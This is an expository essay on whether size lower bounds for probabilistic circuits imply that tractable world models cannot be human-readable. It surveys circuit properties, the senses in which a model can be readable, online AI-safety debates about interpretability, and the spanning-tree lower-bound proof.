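# Whether circuit size lower bounds imply that tractable world models cannot be human-readable

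## How a probabilistic circuit works and what reading one would mean

A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution in a form that lets many questions about it be answered exactly, in time proportional to the circuit's size. Theorists have proved that some distributions have no small circuit of this kind. The question is whether those proofs imply that an AI system's model of its world must be too large for people to read if it can be used to compute exact answers efficiently.

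A world model is the part of an AI system that represents how its environment works and predicts what will happen. Peharz (2026), in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, counts representing such a model, reasoning and learning among the minimum requirements for any AI system. World models take many forms, from sets of logical axioms to the weights of a neural network. Here, the world model is a joint probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every complete state of the world. A complete state gives every variable a value. Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020), in *Probabilistic Circuits*, use the example of navigation software for a commuter in Los Angeles. Its variables are the weather, the time of day and whether each street has a traffic jam, and the commuter might ask for the probability that the weather is rainy and a particular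 boulevard is jammed.

Nobody could write such a distribution out as a table, because even thirty streets, each either jammed or clear, have 2^30 combinations, which is more than a billion. Practical models use shorter representations, but these usually make questions about the distribution harder to answer. A Bayesian network, for instance, represents the variables as nodes and their direct dependences as arrows. It quickly gives the probability of any complete state, but a marginal probability, which concerns only some of the variables, requires a sum over all values of the others. Leland and Choi (2025) note in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* that this task is #P-hard in general. That makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which no efficient method is known. Most neural generative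 models have the same difficulty. They produce good samples, but their users have to approximate marginal and conditional probabilities.

A model is tractable for a class of questions if it answers every question in the class exactly, in time polynomial in the size of the model. Choi and colleagues stress that tractability depends on the class of questions. A Bayesian network, for example, is tractable for complete states but intractable for marginals. Because the time is measured relative to the model's size, even a guarantee of linear time is of little use if the model has more parts than any computer can store.

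### Inputs, products and weighted sums

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of small calculations that run from a set of inputs to a single output, called the root. An input node holds a simple distribution, usually over one variable. A product node multiplies the values it receives, which treats the corresponding groups of variables as independent. A sum node mixes several distributions into one by taking a weighted sum of the values it receives, with non-negative weights. Many papers use the older name "sum-product network", after *Sum-Product Networks* (2012) by Poon and Domingos.

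A small probabilistic circuit might model two variables, rain and a wet street. One product node combines an input that gives rain a probability of 0.9 with an input that gives a wet street a probability of 0.95. In a second product node, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. A sum node at the root weights the first product by 0.3 and the second by 0.7.

To find the probability that the street is wet, we set each wet-street input to its probability of "wet". The question doesn't specify whether it rains, so we set each rain input to 1, the sum of its probabilities for rain and no rain. The products then equal 0.95 and 0.2, and the root equals 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.285 + 0.14 = 0.425. We can answer other questions by changing only the input values.

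| Question | First product | Second product | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(wet) | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.425 |
| P(rain) | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.34 |
| P(rain and wet) | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2705 |

Each row takes one pass through the graph, which uses every edge once. A conditional probability takes two passes because it is a ratio of two probabilities. For example, P(rain given wet) = 0.2705 / 0.425, or about 0.64.

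The circuit has six edges, four from the inputs to the products and two from the products to the root. Below, size means the number of edges. Some papers count nodes instead, and this circuit has seven. The choice doesn't affect whether size grows polynomially or exponentially, since a graph with *n* nodes and no duplicate edges has fewer than *n*² edges.

Rain and the wet street are independent within each product, but the sum node makes them correlated in the circuit as a whole. If they were independent, P(rain and wet) would be 0.34 × 0.425, or about 0.14, but the circuit gives 0.27.

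Stacking these pieces produces very compact models. If thirty separate pairs of variables each have a six-edge circuit like this one, and one more product node multiplies the thirty results, the whole circuit has 210 edges. Expanding it into one flat mixture would give 2^30 terms, so the size of a circuit is a poor guide to how many situations it distinguishes.

### The four properties

The one-pass method works only for circuits that satisfy certain conditions. The most important is decomposability, which requires the inputs of every product node to depend on separate sets of variables. Suppose a product node multiplied two inputs that both depend on rain, each with the value 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain. The correct total over the two cases is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, but the one-pass method replaces each input with its own total and gets 1 × 1 = 1.

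Smoothness requires all inputs of a sum node to depend on the same variables. If the second branch of the rain circuit lacked its wet-street input, it would have the same value whether the street was wet or dry. A correct total over both cases would include that value twice, but the single pass includes it only once. Peharz calls smoothness "a bit of a cosmetic property", and for discrete variables an algorithm can restore it with at most a polynomial increase in circuit size.

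A smooth and decomposable circuit can compute any marginal or conditional probability in time linear in its size, provided its input distributions are easy to handle. Means and covariances are also tractable. Choi and colleagues prove a converse, that a circuit must be smooth and decomposable if its structure gives correct marginals by this method for every choice of weights.

Finding the single most probable state of the world takes more structure. Replacing each sum with a maximum and keeping the best branch can give the wrong answer. Suppose a sum node has three inputs with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the first gives state A probability 1 and the other two give state B probability 1. This method picks A, which has probability 0.4, although B has probability 0.6. In a deterministic circuit, at most one input of each sum node is non-zero for any complete assignment, so the sum equals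 the maximum and this error cannot occur. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) explains that this query is therefore also tractable for circuits that are smooth, decomposable and deterministic.

The rain circuit is not deterministic, since a rainy day with a wet street gives a non-zero value in both products. But the same distribution can be represented by a deterministic circuit that also has six edges. Its root is a weighted sum of two branches, "rain" with weight 0.34 and "no rain" with weight 0.66. The probability of a wet street is about 0.796 in the first branch and about 0.234 in the second.

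Structured decomposability is a stricter form of decomposability. *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) defines it by a vtree, a fixed tree that prescribes how every product node must split its variables. If the vtree separates rain and wet street from traffic and accidents, no product over those four variables may pair rain with traffic. Two circuits that follow the same vtree can be multiplied efficiently into a third, which makes it possible to answer questions that involve more than one model. *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) covers examples such as the divergence between two distributions. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2024) points out that circuits under this restriction can be less compact than decomposable circuits in general.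 Each further property allows more exact queries but fewer circuits, so the claim that a distribution "has no small circuit" is incomplete without the type of circuit.

### What a single node means

Reading a circuit requires knowing what its parts stand for, and part of the answer is precise. If the weights at every sum node add up to 1 and the input distributions are normalised, then every node in a smooth and decomposable circuit is itself a probability distribution over the variables below it. The proof works upwards from the inputs. A product of distributions over separate variables has a total probability of 1, because its total is the product of its factors' totals. A weighted average of distributions over the same variables also has a total of 1, because the weights add up to 1. Peharz adds that any smooth and decomposable circuit can be given normalised weights without changing its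 structure or distribution.

This means that a person can stop at any node and ask what distribution it represents. In the rain circuit the first product describes a situation in which rain and a wet street are both very likely, and the second a situation in which both are unlikely. (The result depends on non-negative weights. Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, study circuits with negative and even complex weights, whose output becomes a distribution only after squaring.)

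A sum node can also be read as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, as *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* (Peharz, Gens and colleagues, 2016) describes. The variable has one state for each input of the node, and the weights are the probabilities of the states. On this reading, the rain circuit first sets a hidden state to 1 with probability 0.3 or 2 with probability 0.7, and then draws rain and street independently from the matching product. Seeing a wet street raises the probability of state 1 from 0.3 to 0.285 / 0.425, or about 0.67. Using the new weights on the two rain inputs gives 0.64 again.

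This reading has to be modified for larger circuits. A sum node may lie beneath one branch of a higher sum node but not another, and its hidden variable has no defined distribution on the branch that lacks it. Peharz and colleagues define one by adding a "twin" node. The twin node's weights don't affect the probability of anything observed, so they are partly a matter of convention, and readers should not treat them as facts about the world.

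The hidden states also have no names. The label "stormy weather" for state 1 would be a guess based on the numbers 0.9 and 0.95. The deterministic version of the circuit requires no guess, because its root chooses between rain and no rain. So two circuits of equal size that represent exactly the same distribution can differ in how easily a person understands their parts. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) attributes "sparse and interpretable routing behavior" to determinism in general. Sparseness follows from the definition, but interpretability is less certain, since a circuit can divide the possible states cleanly along a boundary for which people have no concept.

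Choi and colleagues draw a related contrast with Bayesian networks, in which a node is a variable and the arrows encode assumptions about dependence. The nodes and edges of a circuit instead specify how to carry out a calculation. Van den Broeck and Choi (2023), in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, call circuits "an assembly language" for tractable reasoning. The comparison also fits the problem of reading a circuit, since a programmer who knows exactly what each assembly instruction means may still struggle to say what a thousand of them are for. *Sum-Product Network Decompilation* (2019) covers converting circuits into Bayesian networks, which goes part of the way back to a readable model, but the networks also contain the latent variables, and somebody still has to work out what those represent.

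### Three senses of "readable"

From here on, a model is readable if people can learn its content by inspecting its parts in the time they have. This definition doesn't specify how much of the model they must understand. The standard reference for the distinctions is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), in which Lipton complained that papers kept claiming their models were interpretable without saying what that meant.

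In the most demanding sense, a model is readable if a person can simulate all of it, which Lipton describes as taking the inputs and parameters and working through every calculation in reasonable time. A person could easily do this for the rain circuit. With a million edges, at one edge per second, computing a single marginal probability would take more than eleven days of nonstop work. Lipton notes that "reasonable" is subjective, but given the limits of human cognition, he expects people to disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. He also distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one answer. A decision tree can be large and still make each prediction by following a single path from the root to a leaf, but the standard pass for a marginal query on a circuit visits every edge, so the work grows with the size of the circuit.

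In a second sense, a circuit is readable if a person can understand each part. Lipton requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Size matters less directly here, because lengthening a list of plain statements doesn't make any of them harder to understand. It matters more whether people have words for what the nodes represent. Even when they do, Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value. For example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. The two rain circuits give a similar reason for caution, since their weights differ although their distributions are identical.

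In the third and weakest sense, a circuit is readable if a person can find and check the part that matters. Someone auditing the navigation software may only want to know how it treats one bridge in heavy rain. The size of the rest of the circuit is no obstacle if the relevant calculation uses a few hundred edges and the auditor can reliably locate them and show that nothing elsewhere overrides them. Lipton does not list this sense, although his remark about decision trees points towards it. It differs from what he calls post-hoc interpretation, which extracts useful information from a model without necessarily explaining how the model works. It also differs from exact queries, which reveal facts about the distribution without anyone looking inside the circuit.

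### The argument under examination

With these terms in place, the argument can be set out as follows.

1. Some probability distributions need enormous tractable circuits.
2. The distribution that describes the world is like them.
3. People cannot read an enormous model.

Therefore, people cannot read a tractable world model.

This argument is a reconstruction. No work discussed here combines its three premises, though two of them have recognisable sources. For the first, Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, prove that no smooth and decomposable circuit of polynomial size can represent a certain fairly simple distribution. Their stated results concern computation, and they draw no conclusion about human readers. Lipton holds something close to the third premise, that a sufficiently large linear model, rule list or decision tree can be less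 transparent than a compact neural network. The second premise is the least secure. Peharz, who has worked on circuits for a decade and plainly advocates them, accepts that some distributions with compact graphical models can be represented only by exponentially large circuits. He nevertheless calls such arguments "not fully conclusive", because tractable models often compete well with intractable ones in practice.

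The strength of the argument depends on what "reading" means. If it means simulating the whole model, the third premise is hard to deny, and it holds for circuits far smaller than any theorem requires. If it means finding and checking the relevant part, the premise is a substantial claim about how circuits are organised that could be false.

"Enormous" is just as vague. A circuit with a billion edges is too big for a person to read but fits on an ordinary computer. The theorems are about how circuit size grows, and exponential growth soon exceeds what any machine can store. For example, 2^100 edges is about 10^30. If a world needed an exact circuit of that size, nobody could build it, so there would be no circuit to read. The conclusion can describe a real system only if the circuit is too big for people to read but small enough to build.

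The argument's first premise is about circuits, but its conclusion is about any tractable world model. Martens and Medabalimi construct a distribution whose marginals an ordinary algorithm can compute quickly, in time of order *n*^1.19 for *n* variables. They take this to suggest that some other kind of model might be as tractable as these circuits and represent more distributions compactly. Unless tractable world models have to be circuits of the restricted type, the argument needs a fourth premise to rule out such models.

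## The main views on whether large world models can be understood

Since 2022, the debate about whether people could read a large world model has taken place mainly in posts and comments on an online AI safety forum. Participants compare neural networks with Bayesian networks, logic and ordinary computer programs, but most of the debate does not involve probabilistic circuits. Some participants think any model large enough to describe the world will be too hard for people to understand, whatever form it takes, while others think good organisation can keep even a huge model understandable. Their arguments rest on examples and expectations, not on tests with actual readers. Researchers who work on tractable models or formal proofs are more interested in what people can learn by querying a model or proving things about it.

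### Labels and scale

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the common belief that probabilistic and causal models are easy to interpret while neural networks are not. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth thinks the diagram looks easy to read mostly because of the names. Words like "season" and "sprinkler" are not part of the mathematics, and the same structure could also describe how room temperature and exercise affect his sleep. Replacing every name with a random string would leave the model's answers unchanged, but a reader could no longer tell what it was about.

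For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. A researcher who finds a neuron that responds reliably to trees, and to nothing else, has interpreted that neuron. Someone who finds a node labelled "tree" in a Bayesian network still has to check that the node tracks trees. The label doesn't help with that check, and it may make people think they already know the answer. Wentworth concludes that people are no better at making these connections in probabilistic models than in neural networks.

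One commenter objected that variables have labels because the data have labels, so removing them changes what the model is about. This objection limits how far Wentworth's argument applies to circuits. In the rain circuit, the inputs for rain and a wet street keep their meaning because they correspond to observed variables, but the data don't fix what the sum nodes' hidden states mean. A large learned circuit can have far more sum nodes than observed variables, so Wentworth's argument could still apply to most of its parts.

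Some of the disagreement is about what "interpretable" means. Another commenter imagined a handwritten tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter, so the commenter considered it interpretable but unreliable. Someone replied that the detector is not interpretable, because interpreting it as a tree detector is a mistake. Both have a point, since the code is readable in the sense used here, and reading it is how a person would discover that the name is wrong.

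Wentworth's argument implies that every kind of model becomes harder to understand without its names. It deals less with size, the main concern of Byrnes (2025) in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*. Byrnes asks where an AI system would store facts such as "tyres are usually black". If programmers wrote these facts into the source code, it would become too long and complicated for anybody to follow, since there are many types of tyre, some are not black, and muddy ones stop looking black. If they didn't, the code would have to define a learning algorithm that discovers the facts. The algorithm could be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, an early large language model whose learned contents nobody could read. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, also questions the hope that somebody could make AI safe by writing a beautiful algorithm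 for intelligence.

Byrnes had earlier made this argument with numbers in a comment on Wentworth's post. He compared a neural network that needs N unlabelled parameters to solve a problem with a probabilistic program that needs M, and he finds it plausible that M is much smaller. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, the probabilistic program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, the ratio is still a thousand to one, but people can't understand either one. He therefore thought Wentworth's title was too strong, and that it would have been safer to say probabilistic and logical systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

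Byrnes returned to the subject in 2024, in an exchange with someone who hoped to make AI safer by working out how intelligence operates. This person gave the example of a neural network that does modular (clock) arithmetic using Fourier transforms. The same calculation in ordinary Python code is much easier to understand. Byrnes replied that the Python version has no unlabelled parameters, which is unrealistic for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. He suggested comparing two image classifiers, one a neural network with 100 million weights and the other a Python program with five million lines and a million nonsense variable names. He thought the program would be only slightly less inscrutable. When the other person guessed that a readable classifier might take a few hundred lines, Byrnes answered that people easily recognise tens of thousands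 of kinds of object.

These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has measured how well people can understand such a program. Byrnes is confident about the cases of 5 parameters and a billion parameters, but he gives no reason to place the limit of human understanding at any particular size in between. Counting parameters can also overstate the difficulty, because a circuit that contains thirty copies of the same six-edge part has many more weights than the part alone but is little harder to understand once a reader notices the repetition.

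### Organisation

A researcher in probabilistic programming, where people write models as programs that make random choices, replied to Wentworth that whether a model's structure makes sense is a separate problem from whether its variables have informative names. The researcher said modellers usually design the set of possible programs so that any program the system learns will have a meaningful structure. For example, one system builds models of time series out of standard components, so a reader can check whether a learned model includes a linear trend, a periodic pattern or a sudden change. Language models had begun to restore readable names in deliberately obscured code, and the researcher expected the same methods to work on learned programs.

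Byrnes accepted this for small models, such as one that generates handwritten characters. He was concerned about a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. It would have to cover the colour of tyres, the etiquette of wearing white, and hunches about which inequality to try in a mathematical problem. He doubted that anyone could label in English all the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses when thinking about mathematics.

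The writer Gwern then proposed as a general rule that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. The probabilistic-programming researcher disagreed and gave three counterexamples: the Unity game engine, which models the physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's software for producing images by simulating light; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. There may be no one who understands all of any one of these, but the researcher considered them far more interpretable than learned neural models. Byrnes agreed that Gwern had exaggerated, and said he would change "useful" to "sufficient for AGI". He also complained that the conversation kept returning to which approach was more interpretable, when he wanted to discuss the possibility that neither would be interpretable enough.

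The three programs show that teams can build and maintain very large models. They are weaker evidence about learned world models, because people wrote them, naming and dividing the parts as they went. The researcher conceded that getting machines to do the same is the hard part and that program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, was still "in its infancy". The programs also contain mostly general rules. A game engine can simulate a falling tyre without storing the fact that most tyres are black, because each game's designers supply such details.

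These three programs are evidence that a large model can be fairly readable, but not that a tractable one can, because all three are simulators, which run from causes to effects. RenderMan, for example, can compute an image from a description of a scene, but it does not give the exact probability of each possible scene for a given image.

Wentworth did not accept even that much about readability. He extended his argument to large human-written programs, where variables often come to differ from what their names suggest, and he regarded many ordinary bugs as examples of this. He accepted that the problem is much worse in machine-generated programs of the same size. Another participant replied that this concession undermined his original claim, since people who call logical and probabilistic systems interpretable usually mean human-designed ones. The response from Wentworth's side was that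 nobody can write by hand a model that solves everything deep learning solves, so a fair comparison has to be between two learned models.

A post on the user forum for Stan, a program for Bayesian statistics, takes a position between these. According to *The key difference, if any, between Stan and Deep Learning*, Bayesian models can be "utterly opaque" unless their authors try to make them understandable, but authors can do this and usually do. Belle and Marcus argue that systems combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning are the most promising route for applications that need structured knowledge. They are mainly arguing against the idea that larger neural networks will be enough. Whether people could read a symbolic model of the same scope is a separate question.

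The most ambitious plan for a large readable model is in Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025). He wants to produce a world model, written in a symbolic language people can follow, that is powerful enough to help work out how to make advanced AI safe. He says interpreting it would be like trying to "understand a vast complex codebase" while learning new physics from a textbook. But he thinks people know how to do these things, whereas interpreting a neural network still requires new scientific ideas.

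Ruthenis's main evidence is the human mind. People can hold only a few things in working memory, yet they understand very complex systems by breaking them into parts, as when biologists describe a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. They can also work from the top down. To predict how a company will fare, an analyst can study the wider economy and then its effects on that company, without modelling every other company. Each step is simple for someone who understands the steps before it. He infers that the world itself has this structure, because the method would not work so well otherwise.

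He then connects readability with compression. In a good hierarchy, a fact shared by many low-level parts appears once, at a higher level, which shortens the whole description. He expects the shortest complete description of natural data to have this form, so a sufficiently powerful compression process should find it. Measuring length in a language such as Python should also lead the process to define any unfamiliar concept in simple steps. A reader could then pick any part of the result, trace its definitions back to ordinary Python, and work forwards from there, learning the new terms in order.

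The comparison with human minds supports a weaker conclusion than Ruthenis draws. People understand a great deal about the world, but nobody has written out their own world model, and the intuitions that Byrnes attributes to Witten are the parts that are hard to write out. Ruthenis admits in a footnote that some of a person's world model may be accessible only through intuition, and he settles for calling the model "symbolic enough". Human reasoning is also mostly approximate, so it is no precedent for a model that answers probabilistic questions exactly. His programme is at an early stage, and he considers the theory well developed for only one of its three subproblems, how to find the high-level concept that a set of low-level variables has in common.

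Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models directly have a poor record. *Why Not Sparse Hierarchical Graph Learning* (2025) accepts that the world's true causal structure seems to be a sparse hierarchy, in which a few simple causes explain rich observations. But it argues that training a model to reproduce this structure directly is worse than training a large, dense neural network. Ruthenis agrees that searching through symbolic structures is an inefficient way to learn. He wants only the final output to be symbolic and leaves open how to produce it.

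*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a related prediction about the world models inside advanced AI systems. Many parts of such a system, including its planner, would need to retrieve information from the world model, so the information would have to be in a consistent format. Researchers who worked out that format could interpret the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time. The post notes that language models of the time did not fit this picture well. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it answered questions about the tower accordingly but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. The post suggests that a unified world model might become useful only in more capable systems, or that existing models already had one that researchers had not yet found.

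Probabilistic circuits are a useful test of this idea because their format is already known, but their hidden states have no names. Knowing the format would not be enough to understand the model "in one fell swoop", the hope expressed in the post, unless something else determined what the hidden states mean.

Even so, it is useful to know how a model performs its calculations. One commenter on Wentworth's post agreed that a mass of Bayesian network nodes is hard to read but considered neural networks much worse. A system built on a large Bayesian network uses a known inference procedure, which leaves less room for unexpected and dangerous computations and less for people to inspect. In a thought experiment from the same discussion, researchers discover that a neural network is really carrying out Bayesian inference on some enormous network. This would be great progress, even if the enormous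 network remained mostly unreadable, and anyone who uses a Bayesian network from the start already has that knowledge.

The reply partly accepted this point, but noted that without the inference procedure, a neural network and a Bayesian network are both just graphs of local calculations. Byrnes made a similar observation in 2024. The procedure for running a language model is also fully known, but nobody can read the learned content. The comparison still favours probabilistic models somewhat. Someone who knows how a neural network multiplies its weights still does not know what an intermediate value is supposed to measure, whereas in a circuit that value is a probability or probability density with a definite meaning.

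### Questions and proofs

Researchers on tractable models see much of a circuit's value in the questions people can use it to answer. For example, an auditor could use the operations that Vergari, Choi and colleagues describe to measure how much a model differs from one that people already trust. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, includes reasoning about the behaviour of machine learning systems among the uses of tractable logical circuits. None of these uses requires understanding a circuit's individual nodes.

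*Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), a blog post, describes a practical example called Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2024. Ctrl-G combines a large language model with a hidden Markov model, a simple sequence model whose unobserved state changes at each step and influences the next word. Users specify a rule for the text, such as including or avoiding a certain phrase. The hidden Markov model estimates how likely the unfinished text is to satisfy the rule after each possible next word, and Ctrl-G uses these estimates to steer the language model. According to the post, the output followed the rules every time. Users get this guarantee without learning what any hidden state stands for, but it covers only rules that a simple word-by-word checker can test, and not whether the text is true.

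Some participants in the forum debate also prefer proving things about a model to reading it. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that engineers secure complex systems by restricting how people build them, rather than by trying to secure an arbitrary system afterwards. Proofs about software can be fairly easy if it was written with proofs in mind, but may be hopeless for a program found on the internet. Decomposability and the other circuit properties are restrictions of this kind. Another commenter thought most people could tolerate an unreadable world model if they could understand and trust the goals of the system using it.

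*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known plan for relying on proofs, in which developers supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

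Such a proof is only as good as the world model, because a system can be provably safe in a model that leaves out the relevant danger. The proposal therefore grades world models by how much assurance they offer. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, even if machine learning helped to produce them, and models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law rank higher still. Under this plan, people no longer have to understand the AI system itself, but at the grade that requires a human audit they still have to examine the world model. If that model has billions of parts, the experts who audit it face the problem that Byrnes describes.

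Byrnes rejected this approach in his 2024 exchange and named Dalrymple as someone who would disagree. Byrnes argued that nobody can prove what an AGI will do in the real world, because no formal system will contain the real world. His opponent thought that proofs would be easier for ordinary code than for neural networks. Byrnes did not deny this, but he doubted that such proofs would establish anything important about safety. The disagreement is partly about scope, since a proof about a bridge or a medical device needs a far smaller world model than a proof about an AGI operating in the economy.

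### Where the views part

None of the forum arguments above cites a lower bound on circuit size. Wentworth relies on the absence of labels, which would be a problem for readers of small models as well as large ones. Byrnes relies on scale, but he infers it from the number of facts in the world. The lower bounds come from researchers who study tractable models, such as Martens and Medabalimi. These writers disagree on four points that affect whether the bounds can support a conclusion about human readers.

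One question is whether a very large model can have a short description. Ruthenis's view depends on this, because he expects a compressed description of the world to be readable step by step. In reply to a similar hope, Byrnes wrote that the visual world is complex and that no algorithm can capture that complexity while remaining arbitrarily simple. A commenter on his essay supported him by citing AI researcher Shane Legg's proof that predicting sufficiently complex sequences requires a comparably complex predictor. But "complex" in that theorem refers to the length of the shortest program, not the number of edges in a circuit. A page of code might generate a circuit of 2^100 edges, in which case a lower bound on the circuit's size would not show that its description is long. Ruthenis would still have to explain how people could get exact answers from the short description without building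 the enormous circuit.

The participants also disagree about natural data. One commenter on Wentworth's post expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks, and far fewer only where people already understand the process well, as in some physics experiments, or where the data are too noisy to support a more detailed model. The theorems cannot confirm this expectation about ordinary data, because their proofs use distributions specially constructed to rule out small circuits. Ruthenis expects natural data to contain enough repeated structure for a compact hierarchy. Both could be partly right if the general patterns are compact but the exceptions, such as muddy tyres, are numerous.

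A third dispute is about whether local structure makes a huge model readable. Ruthenis thinks it does, because each step needs only a few ideas at a time, and the probabilistic-programming researcher makes a similar claim about well-organised software. Byrnes thinks a billion unlabelled parts remain inscrutable however orderly the program that contains them. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* unintentionally gives him some support. It argues that advanced systems will need unified world models because "everything is connected to everything else", and a fact about market economies might turn out to matter for a question about formal reasoning. If such connections are common, an auditor who understands one part of a model cannot be sure that a distant part won't change the answer.

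Finally, they differ over how much queries can replace reading. A tractable circuit gives exact answers, but only to questions stated in terms of its variables. The navigation software has a variable for each street, so an auditor can ask about a particular bridge. Byrnes's examples of what matters for AI safety, such as the difference between advising a person and manipulating one, are much harder to express. If no observed variable represents manipulation, an auditor must either define it using existing variables or read the circuit to find a hidden state that represents it.

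## What the size lower bounds prove

A simple parameter count shows that some distributions have no small circuit. A distribution over *n* binary variables has 2^n − 1 free probabilities, and circuits with far fewer adjustable weights can represent only a tiny part of the possible distributions. But the same argument applies to small models of every kind, and most of the distributions it excludes are patternless tables that nobody could learn or use.

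Poon and Domingos noticed that essentially every known model with tractable marginals was equivalent to a smooth and decomposable circuit, and they speculated that the same was true of every distribution with tractable marginals. Martens and Medabalimi refuted this with the following, more telling example.

### The spanning-tree distribution

A spanning tree on *m* points is a set of edges that connects all the points without forming a loop, and it always has *m* − 1 edges. Martens and Medabalimi use one binary variable for each possible edge between two points, which makes *n* = *m*(*m* − 1)/2 variables. Their distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other set of edges zero probability.

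Three points have three possible edges, *a*, *b* and *c*, and any two of them form a spanning tree. Each of the three trees therefore has a probability of 1/3. Four points have 16 trees, and *m* points have m^(m−2).

The marginals are easy to compute because Kirchhoff's theorem expresses the number of trees as a determinant, which can be evaluated in polynomial time. For the triangle, the determinant is (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *c*) − *b*², which equals *ab* + *ac* + *bc*, with one term for each tree. Setting all three letters to 1 gives 3, the number of trees. Setting *a* to 0 leaves only *bc*, so one tree in three lacks edge *a*, and the probability that *a* is present is 2/3.

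The formula needs the subtraction because multiplying out (a + b)(b + c) produces the three trees and also b², which is not a tree. A circuit whose weights and inputs are all non-negative cannot remove a term that one of its nodes has produced.

### Why no small circuit can represent it

The proof begins by breaking a circuit into simple pieces. *Lower Bounds for Tropical Circuits and Dynamic Programs* (Jukna, 2014) describes the general method. It starts at the root and keeps moving to the larger input until it reaches a node that accounts for between a third and two thirds of the whole. Everything the circuit computes through this node is the product of the node's function and some other function. The method then sets the node to zero and repeats the search on the rest of the circuit until nothing is left.

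Martens and Medabalimi prove that a smooth and decomposable circuit of size *s*, measured in nodes, is a sum of at most s² such products. In each product, one function depends on between a third and two thirds of the edge variables, and the other depends on the rest.

No term in this sum is negative, so every product must be zero for any set of edges that is not a tree. Otherwise the total would be positive for that set. This is a severe restriction, because neither function in a product depends on all the edges. Suppose a product consists of the functions *g* and *h*, and colour an edge red if *g* depends on it and blue if *h* does. Suppose also that a triangle has two red sides and one blue side. If *g* is positive for some set of red edges that includes both red sides, and *h* is positive for some set of blue edges that includes the blue side, the product is positive for the two sets combined.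 But the combined set contains the whole triangle, which is a loop, so it cannot be a tree. The product must therefore be zero either for every tree that contains both red sides or for every tree that contains the blue side.

Every two-coloured triangle restricts the product in this way. Martens and Medabalimi show that for *m* of at least 20, there are at least m³/60 of these triangles, about a tenth of all triangles. They then estimate how many trees satisfy all the restrictions, using a random walk that generates every spanning tree with equal probability. The walk moves between points at random, and whenever it reaches a point for the first time, the edge it just used joins the tree. A long walk has many chances to violate a restriction, so few trees satisfy them all. Each product can cover at most a fraction 2^(−m/15120) of the trees.

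Covering all the trees therefore takes at least 2^(m/15120) products. There are at most *s*² products, so *s* must be at least 2^(m/30240).

### From the theorem to actual numbers

For *m* = 100, this bound is about 1.002. Counting the inputs shows that the circuit needs at least 4,950 nodes, one for each variable in the distribution. The bound reaches a billion only near *m* = 904,000, where there are about 409 billion variables. It doesn't overtake the number of variables until *m* is about 1.19 million.

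By itself, the stated bound gives no useful information about any circuit that people might build, because the proof was meant only to establish exponential growth. Martens and Medabalimi say that a tighter analysis could probably reduce the constant substantially.

A close relative of their distribution has a much stronger lower bound. In this version, one point is the root and every edge of a tree points towards it. Each of the other points then has exactly one parent, so *m* − 1 variables, each specifying one point's parent, describe the same trees. Jerrum and Snir proved in 1982 that monotone circuits for this directed version have size 2^Ω(m), meaning at least 2^(cm) for some positive constant *c* once *m* is large enough. A monotone circuit only adds and multiplies, starting from its variables and non-negative constants. The result applies directly to probabilistic circuits over the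 parent variables, because Martens and Medabalimi show that smooth and decomposable circuits correspond exactly to monotone circuits of the type needed here.

Jukna and Seiwert (2018) explain in *Greedy Can Beat Pure Dynamic Programming* that the direction of the edges is crucial to Jerrum and Snir's argument. Combining the same idea with a sharper decomposition gives explicit numbers. Chattopadhyay, Datta and colleagues (2021) use this decomposition in *Monotone Complexity of Spanning Tree Polynomial Re-visited* to break a circuit of size *s* into at most *s* products instead of *s*².

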